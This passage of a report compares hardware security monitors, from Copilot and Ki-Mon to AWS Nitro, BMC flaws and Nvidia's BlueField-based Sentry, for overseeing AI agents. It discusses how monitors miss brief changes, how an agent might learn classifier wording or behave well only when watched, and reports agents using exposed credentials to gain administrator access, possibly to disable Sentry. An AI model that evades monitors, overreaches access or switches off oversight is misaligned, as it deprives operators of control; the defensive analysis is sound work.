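Copilot reported any change to the memory it checked, so it didn't need a description of each rootkit and could detect new ones that changed that memory. However, the kernel has many tables like the system call table, and the team chose the one that rootkits changed most often. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that this left "many opportunities for clever rootkits to pass unnoticed". The result is good evidence that a separate card can detect tampering, but testing it on 12 known rootkits doesn't measure how often it would miss a new one.

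To measure Copilot's effect on the server's performance, the team ran a web server on the host and simulated 90 clients making continuous requests. They ran four 30-minute trials for each setting.

| Time between checks | Web-server throughput lost |
| --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| None (continuous checking) | 13.5% |

Copilot slowed the host even though it ran entirely on its own processor, probably because the card and the host competed for memory and the PCI bus. Nvidia claims that Argus, which also runs on its own processor, has zero overhead. Argus could slow its host in the same way, but the effect should be much smaller on a modern server.

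The card also had trouble with records that change quickly. Software in the kernel can lock a record so that nothing else changes it during a read. A card cannot do this, so it may read a mixture of old and new data. Copilot could reread records that rarely change, such as the list of modules. Petroni and colleagues thought rereading was unlikely to work for the table of running processes, which changes constantly. Argus reads that kind of record all the time, and Nvidia does not appear to have explained how Argus handles this problem.

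### Vigilare: catching brief changes

Copilot took snapshots, so it could miss a change that an intruder reversed before the next check. Vigilare, a 2012 monitor, addressed this by continuously watching the memory bus, the shared set of connections that carried the host processor's writes to memory. Its hardware copied the bus traffic, kept only writes to protected parts of the kernel, and passed those to a separate processor for checking.

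*Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017), a doctoral thesis by one of Vigilare's designers, compares Vigilare with a snapshot monitor modelled on Copilot. Moon wrote a test rootkit that changed the system call table, waited between 10 milliseconds and one second, and then restored the table. Vigilare detected all 500 of these attacks and did not measurably slow the host.

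The snapshot monitor detected more attacks when it took snapshots more often, but it also slowed the host's memory more. With one snapshot a second, it slowed memory by only about 0.5% but detected no more than 5% of the attacks that lasted under 50 milliseconds. With a snapshot every 50 milliseconds, it detected all the attacks that lasted longer than 50 milliseconds but slowed memory by 17.5% on average.

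A later version of Vigilare could also block a forbidden write before it reached main memory. The check added one clock cycle to an operation that normally took about 12, and the host could hide most of that delay by overlapping one operation with the next. The design resembles an inline check in Tower, but holds up memory writes instead of network messages.

### Ki-Mon: data that is supposed to change

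Vigilare protected only memory that should stay the same after the kernel starts, so it could treat every write there as an attack. But much of the kernel's data changes during normal operation. For example, if an entry disappears from the list of loaded modules, an administrator may have removed a driver, or a rootkit may have hidden itself.

*KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) extended continuous monitoring to this kind of data. KI-Mon recorded the new value as well as the address of each write. For some records, it only had to check the value against a short list of permitted ones. For example, the entry the kernel follows to read a file should always point to the code of a known file system, so KI-Mon ignored writes that pointed it to such code and reported any others.

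Ki-Mon needed more context to judge other changes. When the host loaded a new module, Ki-Mon saved a hash of the module's code, waited 30 milliseconds and checked whether the module was still on the list. If it had disappeared, Ki-Mon checked whether its code was still in memory, which would mean the module had probably been hidden.

The team ran 100 trials in which a module appeared on the list very briefly. Ki-Mon detected all 100. A monitor that took 1,000 snapshots a second detected four, and one that took more than 10,000 a second detected 70.

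Vigilare and Ki-Mon were research prototypes on small, slow systems. Ki-Mon's host ran at 50 megahertz, far slower than a modern server, and the prototype could monitor only eight regions of memory at once. Lee and colleagues expected that a practical version might need tens or hundreds of rules. If suspicious writes arrived faster than Ki-Mon could process them, its queue would fill and it would lose some of them.

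### Why Argus still takes snapshots

Nvidia called its September launch post on the Nvidia platform a reference for "continuous in-silicon agent monitoring". "Continuous" fairly describes Tower, which can check every request that crosses the card, but Argus scans memory at intervals, as Copilot did.

The reason is probably that a PCIe card in a modern server cannot observe the connections between the processor and its memory, whereas Vigilare and Ki-Mon were connected directly to the host's memory bus. The card can request the contents of an address, but it is not notified when the processor changes them. Continuous monitoring would need extra hardware in or beside the host's processor. Nvidia designs the Vera CPU as well as the BlueField-4, so it could in principle add this hardware, but it does not appear to have announced plans to do so.

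Argus therefore uses Copilot's method on the kind of changing data that Ki-Mon was built for. This matters less for an agent's ordinary commands than Ki-Mon's results might suggest, because the snapshot monitors' scores imply that the change in Ki-Mon's test lasted less than a tenth of a millisecond. A command that runs for 10 milliseconds would be much easier to catch with a scan every millisecond, if Argus could finish each scan that quickly.

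Continuous monitoring solved the problem of brief changes, but later research found that outside monitors still had an incomplete and not fully reliable view of a host's memory. *Extrax* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reported that a common type of processor cache could seriously undermine monitors that watch memory traffic, and proposed additional hardware to fix this. Ki-Mon's designers considered the semantic gap an innate weakness of outside monitors. They mentioned a helper program on the host as one remedy, but an intruder who controlled the host could interfere with it.

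Researchers continued to work on separate monitors despite these limits. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used a second processor that Intel already included in its computers, so their system needed no extra card. They described it in *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*.

### Copilot and Sentry compared

| | Copilot | Sentry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a violation | Any unexpected change to the kernel memory it checks | A forbidden request, an unapproved program or suspicious behaviour |
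| How often it checks | Every 30 seconds by default | Every request through Tower, plus memory scans at intervals the operator chooses |
| What it can do | Report to a person | Refuse a request or quarantine the agent |
| Whether the monitored program can reason about being watched | No, although its author can | Yes |

Copilot's task was much easier than Sentry's. Kernel code should rarely change, so the card could check it by comparing two hashes, without judging anyone's intent. Nvidia's October post on Sentry begins by observing that an agent can complete its assignment and still cross a security boundary. Copilot would not detect a fraudulent refund issued by an unmodified invoice agent.

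The Maryland team considered 30 seconds a cautious interval because attackers usually broke in and returned days or weeks later. An AI agent can continue immediately, and over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection it could send out 3.75 gigabytes before the next check.

Copilot also depended on a person to act on its reports. It was not the host's network card, so it could not cut off an intruder's connection. Petroni and colleagues planned to investigate automatic responses, such as having the card overwrite altered kernel code with a clean copy. Sentry can quarantine an agent because its card, the BlueField-4, both reads the host's memory and carries its traffic.

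The last difference may matter most for AI agents, because an agent can change its approach during a job, while a rootkit follows the instructions its author wrote. The author might know about Copilot and prepare for it, which is why the Maryland team suggested making the time between checks unpredictable. But if Copilot still caught the rootkit, the author had to write a new version and try again.

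Secrecy is also unlikely to protect Sentry for long. Lee and colleagues gave the host no connection through which it could interact with Ki-Mon, but Tower answers the agent's requests, and each refusal is evidence that something is checking them. Nvidia has also published much of the design, so a model may have read about Sentry in its training data. An agent that expects scrutiny might follow the rules only while it believes Sentry is running. In that case, its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

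Operators should therefore choose rules that work even if the agent knows them word for word, such as a ban on refunds. A classifier is less reliable, because an agent that gets repeated refusals may learn which wording the classifier accepts.

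## Amazon's Nitro: separate cards that control a cloud server

Copilot could inspect its host but not control it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses separate cards to control whether a server may start, which hypervisor it loads and how it connects to anything outside.

AWS launched this design, the Nitro System, in 2017. According to AWS's security design paper (2024), everything launched since the start of 2018 on EC2, AWS's server rental service, runs on Nitro.

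Most customers rent a virtual machine on a server that other customers also use. A program called the hypervisor divides the server's processors and memory among the virtual machines. In conventional designs, the hypervisor and its helper programs also handle networking, storage and management, so a flaw in any of these could expose every customer on the server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains how Nitro splits up the work:

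- **Nitro Cards** handle networking, storage and management on their own processors. The main card, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest of the server.
- **The Nitro Security Chip** sits on the main board and prevents unauthorised changes to firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware.
- **The Nitro Hypervisor** runs on the main processors and does little except divide them and the memory among customers. It has no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no way for anyone to log in.

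### Starting a server

The order in which a Nitro server starts shows how little authority its main processors have:

1. The Security Chip holds the main processors in reset, so they cannot run anything.
2. The Nitro Controller starts and checks its own software in stages. If something has changed, the keys for the next stage stay locked and the server goes out of service.
3. The Controller checks the firmware on the rest of the server.
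4. The Controller instructs the Security Chip to release the main processors.
5. The processors load the hypervisor from a read-only drive that the Controller provides.

When a customer orders a virtual machine, EC2's management service sends the command to the Controller, which directs the hypervisor to set aside processors and memory.

The Security Chip matters most when a customer rents a whole server without a hypervisor, which AWS calls bare metal. That customer controls the main processors completely, but the chip blocks attempts to hide malicious code in the firmware, where it could attack the next customer.

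The Controller can also stop a single virtual machine or reset the whole server. A card with these powers could stop the local programs that Sentry's quarantine leaves running.

### The path of one packet

Suppose the invoice agent runs in a virtual machine on EC2 and requests invoice 1042 from a billing server in another virtual machine.

1. The agent's virtual machine puts the packet in its own memory and notifies its network card. This is really a share of a Nitro Card that the hypervisor assigned to it earlier.
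2. The Nitro Card fetches the packet directly, without involving the hypervisor.
3. The card applies the customer's network settings, which determine whether the machine may contact that address and where to send the packet.
4. On newer servers, the card encrypts the packet. The key exists in readable form only in the cards' protected memory.
5. A Nitro Card in the other server decrypts the packet and delivers it to the billing server.

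The main processor determines a packet's contents, but the card controls whether and where the packet is sent, and encrypts it. Even an agent that took over the hypervisor could not read the encryption keys, and it could reach the network only through the card.

If the agent requested a refund instead, the card would treat the packet the same way, because its rules cover only which machines may communicate.

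According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's hypervisor and Controller wait for commands and never start a connection on the management network. The Controller's logs leave only when the management service collects them. Any attempt by either part to start a connection therefore indicates a bug or a break-in, and raises an alarm. Sentry has no equally simple rule for agents, because an agent has to start connections to do its job.

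### Keeping Amazon's staff out

Nitro also protects customers from AWS itself. AWS says no employee can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory. Staff can only use a limited set of management commands, none of which gives access to customers' data, and the system logs each use. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) says these restrictions are also in AWS's service terms.

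Nitro's design prevents engineers from investigating a fault on the server where it happened. In rare cases, they have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware. Sentry's operators would find this restriction hard to accept, because investigating an agent often means looking at what it read and wrote.

AWS hired the British security company NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro's design (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The review covered seven claims, including that employees cannot log in to the servers, that no management command can reach customers' content, and that servers run only tested and signed software. Redford and Kuan (2023) found that the design supported all seven (*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the full report). They also noted that AWS limits how many resources one employee can affect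 in a given period, so a malicious insider could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

NCC based its review on interviews with AWS engineers and documents that AWS supplied, and did no hands-on testing. It did not assess the cards, their software or the hypervisor, and it said it could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. Wilson writes in the slides that the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". That is fair as a description of the design, but the review gives little evidence about bugs in the finished product.

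### Proving that customers are separate

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the finished product, the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps virtual machines apart. AWS has used formal verification on it, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers. InfoQ (2026) reported that the engine became generally available in June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor.

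*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes an engine that runs beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The hypervisor still chooses which virtual machines to create and how much memory they get, but it can no longer access their data directly. It has to send a request to the engine, which checks it first.

This division made the proof feasible. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the division to the computer scientist John Rushby, who proposed in 1981 that a small "separation kernel" should enforce isolation without deciding what to isolate.

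The proof of confidentiality uses an idea called noninterference. Write s ≈ t if an observer cannot tell two states of the system, s and t, apart. The system keeps its secrets if this holds for every step it can take:

```
if   s ≈ t
then step(s) ≈ step(t)
```

Amazon Science illustrates this with two simple machines, each with one public and one private register (a small store for a number). Suppose both run the instruction "if the private register is 1, set the public register to 1":

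| | Private register | Public register before | Public register after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The machines look the same before the step and different after it, so an observer can work out the private number, and the instruction fails the test. AWS proved that the operations it has verified pass the test, not counting information that a virtual machine is allowed to release.

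Even for such a small program, the models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 in December 2025, and a computer checks every step of the proofs. Chong, Dockins and colleagues say that the work covers the main operations for managing virtual machines but not yet those for managing PCI devices, the category that includes the Nitro Cards. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into a runnable program, work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

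Columbia University had already developed SeKVM, a hypervisor with a mathematical proof of security, which Columbia Engineering announced in May 2021. AWS's advance was to apply such a proof to a commercial cloud service.

The Isolation Engine also complicates the case for separate hardware, because it runs on the main processors rather than on a Nitro Card. Its proof is evidence that a small, carefully designed program can be a strong barrier even on the machine it protects. AWS has also proved some properties of the Controller, including that no network input can cause a memory error in the code that reads its commands. This is a useful precedent for Sentry, which must process text from agents that may be hostile.

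### Why intent is harder to prove

Mathematicians can define exactly what it means for no virtual machine to be able to read another's memory, because that property concerns only addresses and bytes. But whether a company wanted a particular refund depends on facts outside the computer. A legitimate refund and one that a malicious email triggered can produce identical requests, so no proof about the requests alone could tell them apart.

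An operator can only measure how often a classifier gets such cases right. Suppose Sentry's classifier checked 10,000 independent harmless messages without a false alarm. A standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about three divided by the number of tests:

```
3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%
0.03% × 950 million requests a day = 285,000 false alarms a day
```

A monitor with a perfect score on 10,000 messages could still raise 285,000 false alarms a day on the busy rack from the earlier example. Showing that the false-alarm rate was below one in a million would take about three million harmless messages without a false alarm. Missed attacks are even harder to measure, because attackers can look for wording that the test did not include. The results could also go out of date whenever the operator changed the model or gave the agent a new job.

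Part of Sentry is closer to Nitro, however. A tool like OpenShell's policy prover can often answer precise questions about fixed rules, such as whether they ever let the invoice agent send a request to "/refunds/". Nvidia could also use Rushby's division and put the code that blocks traffic in a small component that it could verify separately from the classifiers. A bug in a classifier then could not widen an agent's access.

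The same difference affects privacy. A Nitro Card handles customers' packets, including any the customer has not encrypted, but AWS gives its staff no command for reading them. Tower has to decrypt an agent's messages to monitor the agent. If AWS staff could use a system like Sentry to read customers' traffic, AWS could no longer claim that its management commands cannot reach customers' content. AWS could avoid this by letting each customer run the monitor and hold its keys and records.

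### Nitro and AI agents at the end of 2026

AWS announced the seventh generation of the Nitro Card on 1 December 2026. It carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous generation and twice as much as a BlueField-4. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS uses the new card's networking in its Vera Rubin servers. If AWS has replaced the BlueField-4 with Nitro Cards in those servers, its customers would have no card to run Sentry on. The servers have no Graviton5 processor, so the Isolation Engine's proof probably does not apply to them. Microsoft's Azure Boost likewise moves networking and storage work to separate hardware.

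On the same day, AWS launched a preview of Greenlight, a service that controls agents' actions. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), customers can write rules in plain language, and Greenlight turns them into formal logic and blocks tool calls that break them. It also searches the rules for gaps and conflicts. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) gives the example of several permissions that together allow an action nobody intended. Greenlight therefore resembles OpenShell's policy prover more than it resembles Nitro.

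*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's view that customers will need to test each rule only once, because a proof covers every situation. That is reasonable for the rule's logic, but a person still has to check that the formal version means what the customer intended.

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports the arithmetic that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used to argue for Greenlight. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, it has only about a 35% chance (the exact figure is nearer 37%) of completing 1,000 steps correctly. If rules caught nine out of ten errors and the agent then corrected them, the chance would rise to about 90%. But rules only catch errors that break them, so an agent that read the wrong invoice from a permitted folder would pass every check and still give the wrong answer.

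AWS is also extending its identity and permissions service to agents and recording their actions in CloudTrail, its activity log, according to TMTPost's *Agent抢了模型和芯片的风头*. Because these services run outside the agent's virtual machine, they offer some of Sentry's separation without a special card, but they mainly cover requests to AWS itself. If the invoice agent uploaded customer records directly to an outside website, CloudTrail would not normally record the upload, but Tower could inspect it as it left.

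## When the separate controller is the weak point: server management chips

Amazon designed the Nitro Cards for its own servers. Most servers from other makers also contain a small separate computer, called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, memory and software, and usually its own network port. It runs on standby power, so it works even when the main system is off.

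If the host that runs the invoice agent freezes, a technician in another city can connect to its BMC to view the screen, restart the machine or install a new operating system. Without a BMC, someone would have to drive to the data centre.

BMCs are probably the most widespread out-of-band hardware, and companies have relied on them for decades. Their record shows what can happen when an attacker takes over the separate controller instead of the host.

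### A flaw that scored 10 out of 10

Many server makers buy BMC software called MegaRAC from the American company AMI and adapt it instead of writing their own. In March 2025 Eclypsium, which sells security tools for firmware, disclosed a MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that could let an attacker take control of a BMC over the network without a password. It received the maximum severity score of 10. In a video on the flaw, Eclypsium names AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers whose servers use the firmware.

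An attacker would have gained the technician's powers over the host, and more. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, they could have installed malware beneath the operating system, altered firmware or permanently damaged the hardware. They could also have made servers restart endlessly, and staff could have stopped this only by going to the machines. An attacker who controlled one BMC might have reached thousands of others on the same management network.

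Censys' *July 2 Advisory* dates the disclosure to 11 March 2025, and AMI released a fix the same month. On 25 June, 15 weeks after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a 16 July deadline for federal agencies to fix the flaw or stop using the product.

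It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium. CISA (2025) based the listing on "evidence of active exploitation" but does not appear to have said who the attackers were or how many servers they reached. The listing is therefore good evidence that attacks took place, but it does not show that they were widespread.

### Powerful, slow to patch and hard to inspect

The separation that protects the BMC from an intruder on the host would probably also have hidden such an attack from the host's security tools. An antivirus program runs on the host's processor and checks the host's files, while the BMC runs different software from its own memory.

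A compromised BMC's traffic still has to cross network equipment that could record it, so Eclypsium's claim that network monitoring is also "blind" to the BMC seems too strong. But Eclypsium says many organisations treat BMCs as an afterthought, leaving them with default passwords, old firmware and poor network isolation. Some are reachable from the internet, and Censys, which scans for exposed devices, published a picture of one MegaRAC login page it had found.

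An intruder can also remain on a server after its operating system is replaced. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated that someone who rented a whole server could leave malicious BMC firmware on it that would affect the next customer. Nitro's Security Chip exists partly to prevent this. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by Eclypsium and Nvidia of how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

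Fixes for BMCs reach customers slowly because they pass through several companies. AMI has to correct MegaRAC, each server maker has to adapt and test the correction, and each customer has to find a time to install it. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reported in June 2025 that some businesses were still waiting for complete patches from their suppliers, three months after attackers learned of the flaw.

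### What an intruder could do from the BlueField card

A BlueField-4 running Sentry would be at least as attractive a target as a BMC, because it both handles the agents' data and controls their access.

| | Typical BMC | BlueField-4 running Sentry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host's power and startup | Controls both | Not its main job |
| The host's memory | Depends on the server | Reads it for Argus |
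| The agents' conversations | Does not normally carry them | Decrypts them for Tower |
| The server's other network cards | Does not normally control them | Controls the ConnectX-9 cards through Astra |
| Evidence after a breach | Keeps a log of hardware events | Keeps Sentry's records |

An intruder on the card could collect access keys from the invoice agent's requests, or let a forbidden refund through and leave it out of the records. They could probably take over the host too, because direct memory access generally lets a card write to memory as well as read it, even though Argus only needs to read. Argus also needs the IOMMU in passthrough mode, which removes some of the host's protection against the card.

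Nvidia says in a mid-2026 post that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the security policies that BlueField enforces, because the card is isolated from the host. That reasonably describes the design's aim, but it holds only if the card's software, settings and administrators are all secure.

### Secure boot and attestation

Nvidia's BlueField-4 datasheet, dated June 2026, lists the card's main protections: secure boot, secure firmware updates, encrypted storage for the firmware and attestation. Secure boot generally works like this:

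1. When the card powers on, a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite checks the digital signature on the first program.
2. If the signature is valid, that program starts and checks the signature on the next one.
3. The checks continue until the card's operating system has loaded. If a signature is missing or wrong, the startup stops.

With signed updates, the card applies the same test to new firmware before installing it. To install their own firmware, an intruder would need the signing key as well as access to the card.

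Neither attestation nor a valid signature rules out bugs. An intruder could use a bug to take over a running program without changing the files on the card, which might then still pass an attestation check based on what it loaded at startup. Old firmware with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so an operator should check that the firmware is current as well as genuine.

Attestation also needs a trustworthy list of correct fingerprints. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes Change Log History*, BlueField's attestation works with a service where Nvidia publishes these fingerprints. This makes the check easy to automate, but the customer has to trust what Nvidia publishes about its own software. If the attestation covers only the programs and not their settings, a card could pass with a Sentry policy that allows everything.

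### The watchdog's own management controller

The BlueField-4 has its own BMC. It also has a separate 1-gigabit management network port, so administrators can reach the card without going through the host.

According to Nvidia's manual for BlueField's BMC, the BMC can restart the card and send it new boot software. Secure boot should reject software without a valid signature, but someone who controlled the BMC could at least turn the watchdog off. The manual tells administrators to change the BMC's default password before doing anything else. It also recommends a mode in which software on the host has no direct access to the card, so the card's isolation from the host depends partly on a setting.

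Nvidia has been making this part of the system more secure. Release 4.15 of BlueField's software removed a requirement to supply passwords in plain text for one method of upgrading the BMC's firmware. Such a password could have ended up in a script or log where an intruder might find it.

Administrators' accounts may be the easiest way in, since someone with a stolen password doesn't need to exploit a flaw. In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials and gained administrator access to a research cluster. If a script on such a cluster had contained the password for the BlueField cards, and the cluster had been able to reach the management network, the agents could have tried to switch Sentry off. Operators should keep these passwords away from any machine where agents work and require a second person's approval to disable monitoring.

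The server's ordinary BMC needs the same care. It has its own network port, so an agent that took control of it might be able to send traffic out without crossing the BlueField card. Tower would not detect that traffic. A firewall on the management network could block it, but only if someone had configured the firewall to do so.

### Published flaws in BlueField

In July 2026 Nvidia disclosed at least three BlueField flaws with a severity of 9.0 out of 10, two of them on 1 July. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) both describe how a user on the host with access to a share of the card, like the one a virtual machine uses for networking, might be able to run their own code on the card. The versions affected by the first flaw include a long-term support release from 2022.

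Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* covers the third, CVE-2026-65094, which affected networking software on the BlueField-3. It might have let an ordinary user of a virtual machine run code outside that machine. Nvidia found the flaw itself and had no reports of attacks. TZ-CERT's *TZCERT-SU-26-3665 (NVIDIA Security Update)* (2026), a notice from Tanzania's computer emergency team, confirms that Nvidia published a bulletin on BlueField on 28 July.

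These flaws are relevant to Sentry because they cross the boundary between host and card. An agent in a container would not normally have its own share of the card. But if it took over the host's kernel, it would probably gain whatever access the host had, and Nvidia designed Sentry to survive a hostile kernel. Operators can reduce the risk by giving the host as little access to the card as possible.

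Earlier flaws were in other parts of the system:

- **2024:** TZ-CERT's *TZCERT-SU-24-0075 (NVIDIA Security Update)* warned that a flaw in the BMC on BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards might let an attacker take control.
- **September 2025:** heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported flaws in several Nvidia products, including BlueField and DOCA. The most dangerous was in BlueField and could let attackers manipulate data. Patches were available, and there were no reports of attacks.
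- **October 2025:** INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes a flaw of medium severity in BlueField's management interface, which only someone who already had high privileges could use.

None of these notices mentions Sentry, and those that specify a card generation name the BlueField-2 or BlueField-3. The BlueField-4 is new, so researchers have had little time to examine it. Published flaws don't prove that a product is badly made, since a company that looks for its own bugs will find more of them. OpenShell has also had at least one published flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-65091* describes how a malicious gateway could use it to run commands, tamper with data and expose information.

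### Getting a fix onto the card

Nvidia urged customers to install the fix for the BlueField-3 flaw immediately, but updating a card can interrupt everything that depends on it. While a BlueField-4 restarts, every agent on that host loses its only path to the model and has to wait, and some long jobs may fail.

Nvidia's *Changes and New Features* describes a partial solution in release 4.16. Administrators can now prepare an update while the card's services keep running, and the card switches to the new version at its next restart. This shortens the interruption, but the card runs the old version until it restarts. A dashboard that listed the update as installed before then could mislead staff, so they should check which version each card is running.

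If a company with 2,000 cards restarts 100 each night to limit disruption, it would still have cards running the flawed version nearly three weeks after receiving the fix. For a flaw that lets code on the host take over the card, it would be safer to pause the riskiest agents first and restart their cards the night the fix arrives.

Customers who buy BlueField cards through a server maker may also have to wait for that company to release a fix. INCIBE dates the flaw in the management interface to 22 October 2025. Dell announced a remedy for its PowerEdge servers in *DSA-2026-121* on 3 March 2026, more than four months later. The flaw was only of medium severity, so Dell may have had little reason to hurry. But the delay resembles the one with MegaRAC, where the original developer's fix was only the first step.

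### Nvidia watching Nvidia

On the day Nvidia presented the OpenShell Reference Architecture, the German technology site Hardwareluxx summed up an obvious objection in the headline *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, or "Nvidia monitors Nvidia" (Schilling, 2026). Nvidia designs the GPUs that run the model, the CPUs that run the agent, the software that limits the agent and the card that monitors it. It also supplies the reference values for checking the card.

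The layers may fail together, since Nvidia's teams may share code, tools and assumptions. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because if an agent escaped through a flaw in Nvidia's software, the main evidence against the company could be the records kept by Sentry, which Nvidia also wrote. And a customer that builds its security rules around BlueField would find it harder to switch to another chipmaker. In *Nvidia's scale-in play*, an analysis based on an interview with Nvidia's head of networking, Vellante (2026) expects the design to speed up trust in AI but also to deepen "Nvidia's foothold on the ecosystem".

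Nvidia's materials contain three answers to this objection, although Nvidia does not present them as replies. The most concrete is that OpenShell is open source, so outsiders can read its code, look for flaws and modify it. But this applies to only one of the platform's two parts. Slashdot's *Nvidia Unveils AI Agent Safety Platform With Hardware-Based Watchdog* (2026) quotes the trade publication SecurityWeek, which describes the platform as open-source software combined with "a reference system design". A reference design does not let customers inspect the code inside each component.

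Sentry includes the open-source Envoy proxy and Open Policy Agent rules engine, but Nvidia does not appear to have published the classifiers, the part of Argus that interprets memory, or the code that connects the open-source components. Customers also have to trust Nvidia for the card's firmware, which matters most because a flaw there could undermine everything above it.

Second, other security companies also work on Nvidia's platform. Kerravala lists Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet among them. According to VentureBeat, Cisco has extended its firewall to BlueField cards, and Palo Alto runs its AI security product on them. A company can also combine Cisco's checks at the edge of the network with CrowdStrike's inside OpenShell, so a malicious prompt that gets past one still has to pass the other.

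This variety helps against classifier errors. If Sentry's classifier missed a hidden instruction in a customer's email to the invoice agent, another company's might catch it. Variety helps much less against a flaw in the card, because an intruder who controlled the BlueField could interfere with Cisco's or Palo Alto's software on it as well as Nvidia's.

The third answer is shared responsibility, one of the five principles in Nvidia's September launch post. It divides safety work among AI labs, the businesses that use agents and hardware companies. That is a sensible way to decide who has to change a default password or write a refund rule, but it doesn't give anyone outside Nvidia the means to check Nvidia's share of the work.

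A single supplier does have advantages. Astra depends on a direct connection between two Nvidia products, which would have been harder for separate companies to design. Nvidia can also fix Sentry without waiting for another firm, whereas fixes to MegaRAC had to start with AMI. Nvidia is not unusual in this, since AWS designs the Nitro Cards, writes the hypervisor and rents out the servers. But Nvidia does not appear to have published an outside review of Sentry comparable to NCC Group's review of Nitro.

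Customers can make themselves somewhat less dependent on Nvidia. Argus can send its findings to other companies' security systems, and a network switch from another manufacturer can keep its own log of the traffic leaving each server. If the switch recorded a large upload that was missing from Sentry's records, the operator would have a reason to suspect the card. The switch could not read the encrypted messages, but it could count the bytes without relying on Nvidia's firmware.

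## Proposals to verify AI rules with data-centre hardware

An independent log from a network switch helps a company check its own watchdog, but it gives little assurance to an outsider who distrusts the company. Suppose two rival countries agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, but the other would own the computers, network cards and logs. Several research groups have proposed hardware that would provide this evidence by monitoring the data centre's owner, whereas Sentry monitors agents on the owner's behalf.

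A data-centre owner is a much more capable opponent than an agent. The invoice agent can attack a card only through software, while the owner can open the server, replace the card, run an extra cable or build a second data centre in secret. The owner also has trade secrets to protect, so an inspector can't read all the traffic as Tower does.

Training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so an inspector could check a random sample and still have many chances to detect a forbidden training run. In that respect the inspector's job is easier than Sentry's, which has to check every request because a single forbidden refund does harm.

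### A secure processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which would add a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or group of chips. The processor would sit between the chip and everything else, where it could read the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both and erase their secret keys if someone tried to open it.

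The processor would do its checks on the spot and sign a short statement, such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train". The inspector would learn that the owner had kept to the limit, but not the exact number or how the model works.

The enclosure would need to be stronger for promises about future use than for claims about past use. For past use, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it would be enough for tampering to leave visible marks that an inspector could find later. For future use, the owner might decide to break the agreement openly, so the enclosure would have to disable the AI chip before anyone could remove the guarantee processor, for example by sending a damaging voltage through the chip.

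The rules would also need to change as AI develops. The processor would accept an update only if enough of the approved parties had signed it. With five countries and a threshold of three, it would install the update once it had valid signatures from three different countries. To stop an owner from ignoring updates, the chip could require a new licence every few months, and each licence could specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use.

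### Counting operations across many chips

Counting the operations in a training run is tricky because the chips exchange results, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, B would send back 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

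Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed:

```
A sends to B:       A = 2,000
B sends back to A:  A = 2,000, B = 1,000
Total:              3,000
```

When two lists have different numbers for a chip, the processor keeps the higher one. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips normally exchange.

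An owner could still try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model, and loading it, disguised as training data, into a supposedly new run. One remedy is to accept outside data only if someone registered its hash three months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10^27 operations through a series of runs of 10^26 each would then take at least 30 months.

### Recording traffic and checking it later

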